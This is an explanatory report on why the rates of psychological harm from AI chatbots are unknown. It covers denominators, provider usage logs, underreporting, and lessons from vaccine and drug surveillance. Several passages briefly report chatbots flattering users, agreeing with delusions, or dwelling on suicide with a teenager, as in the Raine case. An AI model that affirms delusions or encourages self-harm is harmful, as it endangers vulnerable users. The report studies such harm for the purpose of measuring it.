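# Access to AI Providers' Usage Data and the Independent Measurement of Psychological Harm from Chatbots

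## What is a denominator, and what data do AI providers hold?

AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the companion characters of Character.AI, run on large language models, which learn the patterns of language from huge amounts of text. More than a billion people use chatbots. In the United States, about half of adults and 64% of teenagers do, according to a Pew survey cited by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026). Many users bring personal troubles to products that were not designed for this. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

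Some of these people have suffered psychological harm, meaning a worsening of their mental state or functioning, such as delusion, self-harm, dependence or withdrawal from others. A few cases are public in detail. Adam Raine, aged sixteen, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his family sued. Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI (SmarterArticles, *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly*, 2026). Whether the chatbot caused the harm is a separate question in every case.

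Nobody outside the AI companies can say how often such harm occurs, and it is far from certain that the companies can either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) searched five literature databases, found 3,137 articles and kept the 119 that dealt with harms to mental health. It concluded that the literature describes many kinds of harm, but that how often they occur and their impact on users remain unclear. Seven of the 119 articles concerned "AI psychosis", the informal name for delusional beliefs that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Six of the seven were conceptual and the other tested chatbots on simulated conversations, so none of them counted patients.

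### The parts of a rate

The rate of a harm is the number of people or events with the harm (the numerator) divided by the number of people, conversations or hours of use among which it could have occurred (the denominator). Case reports supply only the numerator.

A hypothetical chatbot has 10,000 users. Half opened an account on 1 January and half on 1 July, and everyone kept using it until the end of the year. In that time, 15 users developed a delusion for the first time. Another 35 already had one when they joined, and all 50 were still delusional in December.

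Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition during a stated period. In December it was 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. That number helps someone plan a crisis service, because they need to know how many users are unwell now. It is a poor measure of the chatbot's effect, since 35 of the 50 were unwell before they first used it.

Incidence is the number of new cases per unit of person-time, and person-time is the sum of the time each person spent under observation. Here 5,000 people contributed a full year and 5,000 contributed half a year:

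5,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 0.5 = 7,500 user-years

Fifteen new cases in 7,500 user-years is an incidence of 2 per 1,000 user-years. A strict calculation would exclude the time of the 35 users who were already ill, since they cannot become new cases, but this would change the result by less than half a percent. Dividing by accounts instead of time would give 1.5 per 1,000 and understate the rate by a quarter, because half the accounts were open for only six months.

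Even a correct incidence is hard to interpret alone, because people also develop delusions without chatbots. The rate ratio is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among comparable people who are not exposed. If comparable non-users develop delusions at 1 per 1,000 person-years, the ratio is 2, and seven or eight of the 15 cases would have been expected anyway. The groups must be comparable because, if lonely or anxious people use chatbots more than others do, the ratio will exceed 1 even if the chatbot has no effect. Diel and colleagues describe some evidence for this concern. In a study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression.

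The unit of the denominator also matters. If the 10,000 users held three million conversations during the year, the same 15 cases come to five per million conversations. That sounds much milder than 2 per 1,000 user-years, though both rates describe the same events.

### What a provider holds

A provider is a company that runs a chatbot and holds the records of its use. It holds several kinds of records, each useful for answering a different question.

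The crudest usage data are counts of active users, broken down by age and country. Researchers could use them to estimate how many people were exposed, and to compare countries or age groups where use rose early with those where it rose late. Surveys provide some of this information. More than half of Americans have used a chatbot and one in three teenagers use one daily, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. But a survey of the general public rarely has enough respondents to track a single product in a small country from month to month, and respondents may not remember what they used. Provider counts are also imperfect. Some people have two accounts and some families share one, the age on file may be false, and a monthly active user may have written only once.

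That last defect is why researchers want the intensity distribution, which describes how usage varies among users, from those who write rarely to those who chat for hours a day. With it, a researcher can convert a count of accounts into hours of exposure and ask whether harm is concentrated among the heaviest users.

Neither layer includes the text of conversations. For that, researchers need session logs, which are stored records of conversations with their text, times, model version and account identifier. Logs can show whether a false belief was already present in a user's first message or developed over weeks, and whether the chatbot challenged it or agreed. In the Raine case, according to an account of the court filings by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, the boy first used the chatbot for homework and came to confide in it over several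 months, and it mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. Outsiders know this only because of the lawsuit. Other researchers have relied in part on chat logs that affected people sent to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. Logs from people who came to harm add detail about the numerator but don't provide a denominator. Providers also have everyone else's logs and can study them in bulk. Wei (2025), in testimony for a congressional hearing, cited an OpenAI study of usage patterns that drew on ChatGPT conversations from November 2022 to July 2025.

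No one can read millions of conversations, so providers use classifiers, which are programs that label whether each conversation shows a sign of distress. These programs are now usually language models. The flags they produce could serve as a numerator, and a provider can count them for every user and every week. But a flag is based only on the text, so it may not reflect the user's actual state. A classifier may flag a novelist drafting a suicidal character and miss a user who hides despair behind questions about homework.

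Providers also hold records of model versions and experiments, which show which version of the chatbot, with which settings, answered which users on which dates. The GAO notes that companies can make a chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) by adjusting its hidden instructions or the rewards it receives in training. If a provider gives an adjusted version to a random share of its users and later compares flags in the two groups, it has something close to a clinical trial. Because users didn't choose their version, any difference is hard to attribute to the kind of people who use each one, and no survey can provide equally strong evidence of cause. But since both groups use a chatbot, such a trial can show that one version is worse than another without showing whether either is worse than using none.

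Finally, account histories link one user's sessions over months or years. They also include the date the user joined, any breaks, and settings such as memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Researchers would need these histories to study whether heavy use or distress came first. An account history may contain hundreds of points in time, compared with two in the study of adolescents.

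A provider still lacks data on most of what a doctor would regard as the outcome. It has no diagnoses except those that users mention, and it does not learn of deaths unless a family, a journalist or a court tells it. It cannot see whether a user has stopped going to school, sleeps three hours a night or spends the rest of the evening on a rival's chatbot. When someone stops using their account, the provider cannot tell from its records whether they recovered, got bored, entered hospital or died. It also has no data on people who never signed up, who are the comparison group for a rate ratio.

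Clinics have the opposite problem, because they know who is ill but seldom know who uses which chatbot. Estimates of how many patients turn to chatbots for their mental health are "largely absent", according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Even if a company published perfect user counts, it would therefore supply only the denominator. Someone would still have to count cases in the same population, by the same definition, over the same period.

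### What makes a measurement independent

A researcher can work on a provider's data without being independent of the provider. Researchers are independent only if they choose the question, see the raw data or at least the code that produced the result, and are free to publish whatever they find.

The choice of research question matters because a company can share its data on some topics and withhold it on others. If it shares records on loneliness but not on suicide, every resulting paper may be sound, yet the literature as a whole may still be skewed toward loneliness.

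Access to the underlying data matters because a single percentage depends on many decisions that readers can't see. OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress relies on its own classifiers, and Diel and colleagues point out that nobody has independently verified it. To check it, researchers would need a sample of conversations with the labels the classifiers gave them, the instructions the classifiers followed, and the counting rule. That rule would specify whether a user with one flag counts the same as a user flagged every day, and whether the denominator is everyone with an account or everyone who wrote that week. Reasonable people could make different choices and get quite different rates.

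A company can reasonably check a manuscript for details that might identify a user, but that does not justify a veto over the findings. Some researchers have partnerships with AI companies, but according to the Center for Humane Technology these are one-off and limited in time, and researchers need inside contacts even to ask for one. Researchers in these partnerships have to trust that the data they receive are accurate and complete. Even if the company has no veto, they may hesitate to publish an unflattering result because their next study depends on the company's goodwill.

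Access to a model is also different from access to data, and some proposals for oversight ask only for access to the model. In a one-page set of policy recommendations, Agnew, Moore and colleagues want developers to report on their performance evaluations and safety protocols and to open their models to external auditors. An auditor with that access can pose as a user in crisis and grade the replies. Researchers already run many tests like this. Of the 29 articles on mental health support that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 18 tested chatbots on scripted prompts. Such tests usually begin in an empty chat, whereas a real user brings a history and personal settings, and replies get worse as a chat goes on. The tests also cannot show how a bad reply affected anyone, since a real user may ignore it.

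### Who says that data are missing

Calls for better evidence multiplied in 2026, but most did not ask for the companies' records. In January, more than 30 experts met in an online workshop that the Delft Digital Ethics Centre ran with support from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published that March, reports the workshop's recommendations that governments treat generative AI as a public mental health concern, that those who assess and monitor AI products track mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and that developers design mental health tools with clinicians and patients. One participant asked for "independent investments to test these effects", but the publication does not mention company data. The GAO's key takeaways list the potential for harm, unproven effectiveness and evolving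 regulations as the challenges. Greene-Sanders (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, came closer to raising the issue of company data by observing that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, but suggested that Congress might fund longer studies rather than seek the companies' records.

Diel and colleagues end with five gaps for future research. They want better evidence on how often chatbots fail in mental health conversations, studies of real patients talking to chatbots, and validated measures of dependence. They also suggest examining the chat histories of people who have had delusions. They do not list access to usage data. Their point about measures is important because it concerns the numerator. One survey they cite found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, but it used a kind of questionnaire that nobody has yet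 checked against clinical assessment, and an exact count of ChatGPT's users would not make that figure more meaningful.

*Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026) announced the results of a two-day meeting that October at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, NPR, 2026). According to SmarterArticles, they agreed on seven research areas, from acute crises and deaths to dependency and child development, and on a plan for shared research infrastructure, which might or might not include company data. The coalition is independent of the AI companies but not neutral, because its founders include campaign groups. One of them, Fairplay, welcomed the prospect of research into "the threat that AI poses" while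 lobbying for chatbot laws. The case for open data and code applies to the coalition's studies as much as to OpenAI's.

Two parties close to the coalition do ask for access. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the conference, had already argued for it in written answers to the US Senate after a hearing in September 2025. He wrote that mandatory access for independent researchers would let society find risks before they became public health crises (Prinstein, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris took part in the first talks about forming the coalition, goes furthest and calls the lack of good data the bottleneck for the whole field. By good data it means transcripts that follow the same anonymous user over weeks and months, and it says explicitly that it does not mean usage statistics or aggregate summaries. On that view, publishing a denominator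 would leave most of the problem in place, because researchers would still lack session logs and account histories.

Prinstein (2025) also raised the main reservation about waiting for any of this, telling senators at the same hearing that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on adolescent development already indicate where the urgent risks lie. That is persuasive for some decisions. For example, a legislator can use what psychologists already know about twelve-year-olds to argue for keeping companion chatbots away from them. But a regulator needs rates from before and after last year's safeguard to know whether it prevented any suicides.

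## Why can a count of reported cases not show how common the harm is?

The public learns about psychological harm from chatbots mainly through news stories, lawsuits and support groups. The number of cases that surface this way depends on how many there are and on how likely each one is to come to light:

reported cases = true cases × probability that a case is reported

The number of true cases depends in turn on how much people use chatbots and how risky that use is:

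true cases = user-years × incidence

A count can therefore rise because people use chatbots more, because a larger share of cases gets reported, or because use has become more dangerous. In the first year of the hypothetical example below, a chatbot has 100 million user-years of use. One case of harm occurs per 100,000 user-years, and 1% of cases are reported.

| Second year compared with the first | User-years | Cases per 100,000 user-years | True cases | Share reported | Reports |
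|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 million | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Twice the use | 200 million | 1 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Twice the reporting | 100 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Twice the risk | 100 million | 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| All three | 200 million | 2 | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |

Someone who sees only the reports can't tell the three middle rows apart. If the provider published its user-years, that person could identify the row with twice the use, but still couldn't tell more reporting from more risk. That would also require knowing what share of cases gets reported.

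### How many cases go unreported

Six things must happen before a case reaches a public database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with the chatbot, keep a record and tell a journalist, lawyer or researcher. The people who run the database must then pick up the story, and it must fit their definition of an incident. If each step happens half the time, fewer than 2% of cases reach the database.

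Some kinds of harm are also much more likely to be reported than others, so the mix of reported harms is a poor guide to the mix of actual harms. A suicide in an English-speaking country has a good chance of being reported if there is a saved transcript and the family is willing to talk to the press. There is almost no chance of a report when someone gradually stops seeing friends because they prefer a companion chatbot.

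Vaccine safety is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how likely a case of harm is to be reported. In the United States, anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run together. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, by Miller, McNeil and colleagues, estimates the share of cases reported by dividing the rate of VAERS reports by the rate other researchers had found in the medical records of large healthcare organisations. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, VAERS received reports of 76% of cases after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine but only 13% after the ordinary flu vaccine. If the two vaccines had been equally risky, the pandemic one would still have produced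 almost six times as many reports per dose. Health officials had promoted reporting during the pandemic, which may explain the difference.

Reporting rates also vary with who gets the vaccine and the type of harm. Among men aged 17 to 44 who received the pandemic vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports per million of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, from the US military and 0.93 per million from civilians. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may have contributed to the difference, though these rates are based on only five and eight cases, respectively. Earlier research that they cite estimated that 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral vaccine were reported, compared with less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

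These percentages could be calculated only because someone had already measured the true rate another way. Nobody has done that for chatbots, so researchers cannot correct the count of reports without first knowing the rate they are trying to estimate.

A method called capture-recapture can partly correct for this. Suppose one list contains 100 cases, a second contains 80, and 20 cases appear on both. The first list includes a quarter of the cases on the second, so if the lists are independent, it probably includes a quarter of all cases, and the total would be about 400. Investigators used this method in 2001 to estimate that VAERS had captured 47% of cases of a bowel obstruction after a rotavirus vaccine. The method would be hard to use for chatbots, because a family that contacts a lawyer is also more likely to appear in the news, and the main incident databases draw on much the same news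 stories. Lists that share sources overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low.

### Cases that would have happened anyway

Reports also include people who would have become ill without a chatbot. This matters most for psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Suppose that 800 million people, fewer than now use chatbots, use one for a year, and that it has no effect on psychosis at all:

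800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 212,800 first episodes

That is more than 4,000 a week. Regular users talk to a chatbot every few days, so nearly all of these episodes would begin shortly after a conversation. Some people would tell the chatbot about their delusions, and their families would later find the transcripts.

The figure is rough. The 95% confidence interval of the pooled rate, from 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of 176,000 to about 254,000 first episodes, and the real uncertainty is larger because the studies' results varied widely and four-fifths of the studies came from Europe. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* reports a fourfold range for a narrower group of disorders, from 10 per 100,000 person-years in São Paulo to 42 in rural Chandigarh. The rate also varies with age. In one of the two sets of primary care records in *External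 validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, it was 96 per 100,000 person-years among men aged about 21 to 40 and 25 among men aged about 63 to 81. If chatbot users are younger than the general population, we should expect more first episodes among them. A provider could improve the calculation considerably by publishing its users' ages and countries.

Suppose that 300 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots are reported in a year. That count is consistent with chatbots having no effect, if about one in 700 coincidental first episodes is reported as a chatbot case. It is also consistent with chatbots raising the incidence of psychosis by 10%, which would add about 21,000 cases a year, if about one in 70 of the additional cases is reported.

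Dividing 300 reported cases by 800 million users and concluding that the risk is negligible is just as wrong, because that assumes every case was reported. Researchers would still need a rate ratio if they had an exact count of users, because even 21,000 additional cases would fall within the uncertainty of the background figure.

Reports and the background rate also measure different things. The background rate covers first episodes that a health service diagnosed. Reports of "AI psychosis" include relapses in people who were already ill and strange beliefs that no doctor assessed.

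### Estimating a trend from the news

A framework for monitoring AI incidents, released in 2026, estimates whether harm is growing faster than use, without trying to establish how common the harm is. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is involved, the circumstances of exposure, the harmful event and the period. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and in exposure separately and compares them. The analyst labels the trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling. Two other labels cover falling exposure, and the analyst can answer "unclassifiable" when there is not enough data.

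One of the framework's worked examples covers conversational AI and self-harm in 2024 and 2025. Its harm estimate comes from two public databases built mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents in 2026, relies on volunteers to submit stories and human editors to review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, which held 9,218 and uses language models to sort news articles.

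The framework uses a language model to check the title and description of every incident in a database for the right kind of system and the right kind of harm, and to estimate how many people were harmed. It then adds up the clear matches to get a lower bound, and reports no trend if either period has fewer than three. For chatbots and self-harm, the search of the AI Incident Database was precise but found few cases, so the researchers added a broader search of the OECD database, which found 8 matching incidents in 2024 and 77 in 2025.

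The researchers also compared the model's judgements with those of four people, using a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The model's agreement with the human raters about which chatbot incidents were full matches averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the humans. The model agreed perfectly with one rater, which made the researchers suspect that this person had seen its labels. The test was small, and it shows only that the model can read a news summary about as well as a person can. Neither the model nor the raters could tell from a summary whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

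The exposure estimate is weaker because providers did not disclose how much people used conversational AI, so the researchers relied on two surveys about related kinds of use. They concluded that exposure had risen, that harm had risen faster, and that the trend was escalating.

Reported incidents rose almost tenfold, from 8 to 77. Pew reported in June 2025 that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. That figure covers one product in one country and doesn't measure how many hours people spent using it. If the number of users worldwide doubled between 2024 and 2025, reported incidents per user still rose almost fivefold, and if it tripled, they rose about threefold. Chance could account for some of the rise, because there were only eight incidents in the first year. Even if every incident was independent of the others, the underlying increase in reports could plausibly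 be anywhere from about fivefold to twentyfold. Growth in the number of users probably explains part of the rise but not all of it.

More reporting could explain much of the rest. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so it may count a death, the lawsuit that follows and a later hearing as three incidents. It also sometimes counts articles about a general pattern as incidents. And after the Raine family's lawsuit made headlines, other families and journalists had more reason to check whether someone who died had been using a chatbot in their last months. Even heavy underreporting doesn't distort the framework's trend if the share of cases reported stays about the same. Its creators acknowledge that this assumption often fails when stories go viral. It is especially doubtful for chatbots and suicide in 2025, so the "escalating"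 label deserves less confidence than the size of the increase suggests.

The same framework gives a firmer answer for self-driving cars, because the data are better. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the matching reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, although the count alone would have suggested that the cars were becoming more dangerous. The mileage estimates are approximate because the researchers extrapolated them from figures published by an industry association and the operator Waymo.

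### What drug regulators do with reports

Drug regulators have far more reports than chatbot researchers do. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing its separate reporting systems, including the drug database FAERS, with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The old systems handled about six million reports a year, according to the FDA. The FDA warns that reports to the new system can't be used to estimate how often side effects occur. Fiscus (2026) notes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the system's public dashboard also carries a warning against using its data alone to "evaluate changes in event rates over time". The same warning applies to the rise from 8 incidents to 77.

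The vaccine system has the same limits. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* says that media attention can change the number of reports, and that the number of people who received a vaccine is usually unavailable. COVID-19 vaccines were an exception, because providers reliably reported the doses they gave. By June 2021, after about 300 million doses of the mRNA vaccines, VAERS held about 1,226 probable cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining, or roughly four per million doses. But the risk varied widely between groups. *Myocarditis Related to COVID-19 and SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination* gives reported rates of 56 to 69 per million vaccinated males aged 12 to 17, and 8 to 10 per million vaccinated females of the same age.

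Breaking the denominator down by age and sex thus revealed a group at particular risk that the overall average had hidden. These were still rates of reporting, and teenage boys and their doctors may have reported cases more or less often than everyone else. But researchers also knew roughly how many cases to expect without the vaccine. Among people aged 12 to 15, the number of cases in the eight weeks after vaccination was 19 times the expected number. Differences in reporting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Chatbot providers could make a similar comparison possible by publishing user counts by age and sex, but it would be convincing only if the excess of cases was large.

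Regulators mainly use reports to detect signals, meaning unusual patterns that deserve a closer look. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency lists potential signals every quarter and evaluates them. It may then decide that the drug is not associated with the risk, require a new warning or a risk-management programme, seek more data, or have the drug taken off the market.

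In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. Its first review of clinical trials found no link, but the result was uncertain because each trial contained so few cases. The agency therefore combined 91 trials, covering 107,910 patients, and found no increased risk compared with a placebo. It also used Sentinel, its system for analysing health insurance records, to follow 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a different diabetes drug. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, it found no increased risk of self-harm. In January 2026, the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the three weight-loss products that carried it (FDA, 2026).

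That warning had been on the labels since the drugs were approved, because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. The later reports about GLP-1 drugs gave regulators good reason to investigate, but did not show that the drugs were dangerous. Two kinds of evidence together settled the question: trials that randomly assigned people to the drug or a placebo, and records that linked each person's prescriptions to their later health. For chatbots, even the second kind would require someone to link the providers' data to medical records.

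### What case reports can establish

With the first rotavirus vaccine, the signal turned out to be real. The United States licensed RotaShield in August 1998 to protect infants against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. By 7 July 1999, infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses, and VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one section of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. According to the CDC, the cases appeared to cluster in the first two to three weeks after vaccination. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes how the agency recommended on 16 July that doctors stop using the vaccine. Later CDC studies suggested a link with intussusception, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

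The CDC acted on fewer reports than the public already has of harm linked to chatbots, while it was still collecting the data that might show whether the vaccine raised the risk. But the timing of the cases supported its argument, because a vaccination happens on a particular day and an unusual number of cases in the following weeks is evidence of a link. Many people use chatbots every day, so an illness that begins soon after a conversation is much weaker evidence.

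Transcripts can partly make up for this. If a chatbot tells a user that strangers are sending him coded messages, the log proves that the reply came from the product, whatever else was happening in the user's life. Researchers have analysed 185 reports and the logs of 19 users. Findings from this kind of material can suggest a mechanism, such as excessive agreement, for others to test in an experiment.

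It is harder to show that a particular person would have stayed well without the chatbot. People who become psychotic often build their delusions from whatever surrounds them, and someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious might otherwise have believed that the television was speaking to him. In that case, the chatbot would have influenced the content of the delusion without causing the illness. A log is more persuasive if the person had no earlier symptoms, if the belief grew step by step with the chatbot's encouragement, and if it faded when the conversations stopped. Several such cases would make it reasonable to believe that chatbots can cause or worsen delusions, but they would not show whether this happens to one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

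Whether case reports justify action before anyone knows the rate depends largely on how much people would lose from the action. When the CDC paused RotaShield, it took into account that the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so infants would lose little protection while it gathered more data. Some changes to chatbots would also take little away from users. A provider does not need to know how many users have died before it stops its chatbot from explaining suicide methods to a teenager in distress. Shutting down a companion chatbot that many adults rely on is a harder decision, because some of them may benefit from it and databases of harmful incidents do not record those benefits.

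## Why do the amount and pattern of each person's use matter?

A count of users treats someone who asks for a recipe once a month and someone who talks to a companion character until dawn as equally exposed. Knowing the total hours of use helps less than one might expect. Imagine two chatbots, each with 100 users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. On Service A, all 100 users spend 30 minutes. On Service B, 90 users spend 10 minutes and the other 10 spend 210:

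(90 × 10 + 10 × 210) ÷ 100 = 30 minutes

Two services, A and B, could each have 100 users and a total of 50 hours of use a day. If harm occurs only when a person uses a chatbot for more than two hours a day, there might be nobody at risk on Service A but ten people at risk on Service B. A researcher with only the totals could not tell the two services apart.

The distribution of use intensity would distinguish them. How much the difference matters depends on how the risk of harm changes as a person's use increases (the dose-response relationship).

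| How risk depends on daily use | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra minute adds the same risk | Same expected harm as B | Same expected harm as A |
| Only use above two hours is risky | Nobody at risk | 10 people at risk |
| Risk grows with the square of the time spent | One-fifth of the harm on B | Five times the harm on A |
| Everyone above 20 minutes runs the same risk | 100 people at risk | 10 people at risk |

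The average is enough only in the first row. Nobody has established which row comes closest for chatbots, and dependence may follow a different one from delusion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some evidence against assuming a straight line. The dose in its randomised trials was how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, not how long they talked. People generally preferred relationship-seeking chatbots to purely functional ones, but the most insistent versions put them off, and the appeal faded with repeated exposure.

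The pattern of use can matter even when the amount is the same. Someone who chats for half an hour every evening and someone who chats for three and a half hours every Saturday night have the same weekly total, but only the Saturday user spends more than two hours in a single session. An hour at four in the morning also cuts into sleep, which an hour at lunchtime does not. A table of weekly totals would show neither difference, so researchers also need the length and timing of sessions.

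### Per user, per message or per hour

Changing the unit of the denominator can reverse a trend. Suppose a provider makes its chatbot more engaging. A million people use it both before and after the change, and they start the same number of conversations, but each conversation now lasts twice as long.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 1,000 | 1,500 | Up by half |
| Per 1,000 users | 1 | 1.5 | Up by half |
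| Per million conversations (20 million in both periods) | 50 | 75 | Up by half |
| Per million messages (100 million, then 200 million) | 10 | 7.5 | Down by a quarter |
| Per 100,000 hours (5 million, then 10 million) | 20 | 15 | Down by a quarter |

The provider could truthfully announce that harm per message had fallen by a quarter, although 500 more people had come to harm. Rates per hour help show whether an hour with the chatbot has become safer. They are a poor way to judge a change that makes people stay longer, because the extra hours enlarge the denominator. The rate per user is better for judging such a change and for planning services.

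Published figures show how large the gap between units can be. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Some simple algebra links the two units:

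flagged messages per flagged user = average messages per user × (0.01 ÷ 0.07)

If the average user sent 35 messages a week, a user with signs of psychosis or mania sent about five flagged messages. Whether those were five out of ten or five out of a thousand can't be determined from the two percentages, and the difference would probably matter to a psychiatrist. Even this calculation isn't possible with OpenAI's two figures for suicide, because the 0.15% of users covers only explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

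Conversations are hard to compare because they vary so much in length. A common rule flags a whole conversation if any message in it is flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, this rule would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more distressed even if they were not. Counting single messages can instead miss signs of risk. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that these signs can be spread across messages and become clear only over time, in which case no single message would deserve a flag.

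### From a week to a year

OpenAI's 0.07% describes one week. The share of users who show such signs at some point in a year depends on whether the same people show them every week. If they do, the yearly figure is also 0.07%. If the signs appear in entirely different people each week, it is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how long an episode lasts:

yearly share = 0.07% × (1 + 51 ÷ length of an episode in weeks)

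The formula counts everyone flagged in the first week, then adds the new cases from each of the following 51 weeks. It assumes that the same people use the chatbot every week, that new episodes begin at a steady rate, and that nobody has more than one episode.

| How long the signs last | Share of users flagged during the year | Number among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| All year, in the same people | 0.07% | 560,000 |
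| 12 weeks | 0.37% | 2.9 million |
| 4 weeks | 0.96% | 7.7 million |
| 1 week | 3.64% | 29 million |

The weekly figure is therefore consistent with half a million people having lasting problems or with 29 million people each having one bad week. The difference matters because people with lasting problems might need a referral to a doctor, while those with brief ones might need only a chatbot that responds well at the time.

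Only account-level histories can show which is more accurate. The provider would have to count how many different accounts its classifiers flagged over the year and how many weeks they flagged each one. It would also have to choose a yearly denominator, because someone who opens the chatbot once a month is missing from most weekly counts of active users.

Classifier errors make it harder to convert a weekly rate into a yearly one. Suppose that half of the weekly flags are correct and fall on the same people all year, while the other half are mistakes that fall on different people each week. The classifier would then flag about 1.9% of users during the year, 98% of them by mistake. A classifier that is good enough for a weekly estimate can therefore be useless for a yearly one, unless the provider counts someone as a case only after flags in several weeks.

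### What OpenAI and MIT found among heavy users

The most detailed public evidence on heavy users comes from work that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. It included a survey of users, an analysis of ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI's staff, and a randomised trial that the two institutions designed and ran together.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them. The classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They classed anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day as a "power user" for the rest of the study, and compared this group with a random sample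 of voice users.

Power users triggered the classifiers more often than the comparison group, and more than twice as often for some cues. But in a subgroup of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most people triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. A researcher who knew only how many hours each person used ChatGPT would therefore pick out many heavy users whose conversations aren't emotional.

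The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. For most, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the rise. The selection rule may also have affected the trends, because people qualified as power users on a day of exceptional use, and whatever was unusual about that day would tend to fade afterwards.

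In the survey, 1,743 power users and 2,333 people in the comparison group answered questions in a pop-up window. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, which only a minority in either group did. Among the roughly 400 power users whose answers the researchers could match to their conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. The survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to reach, because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

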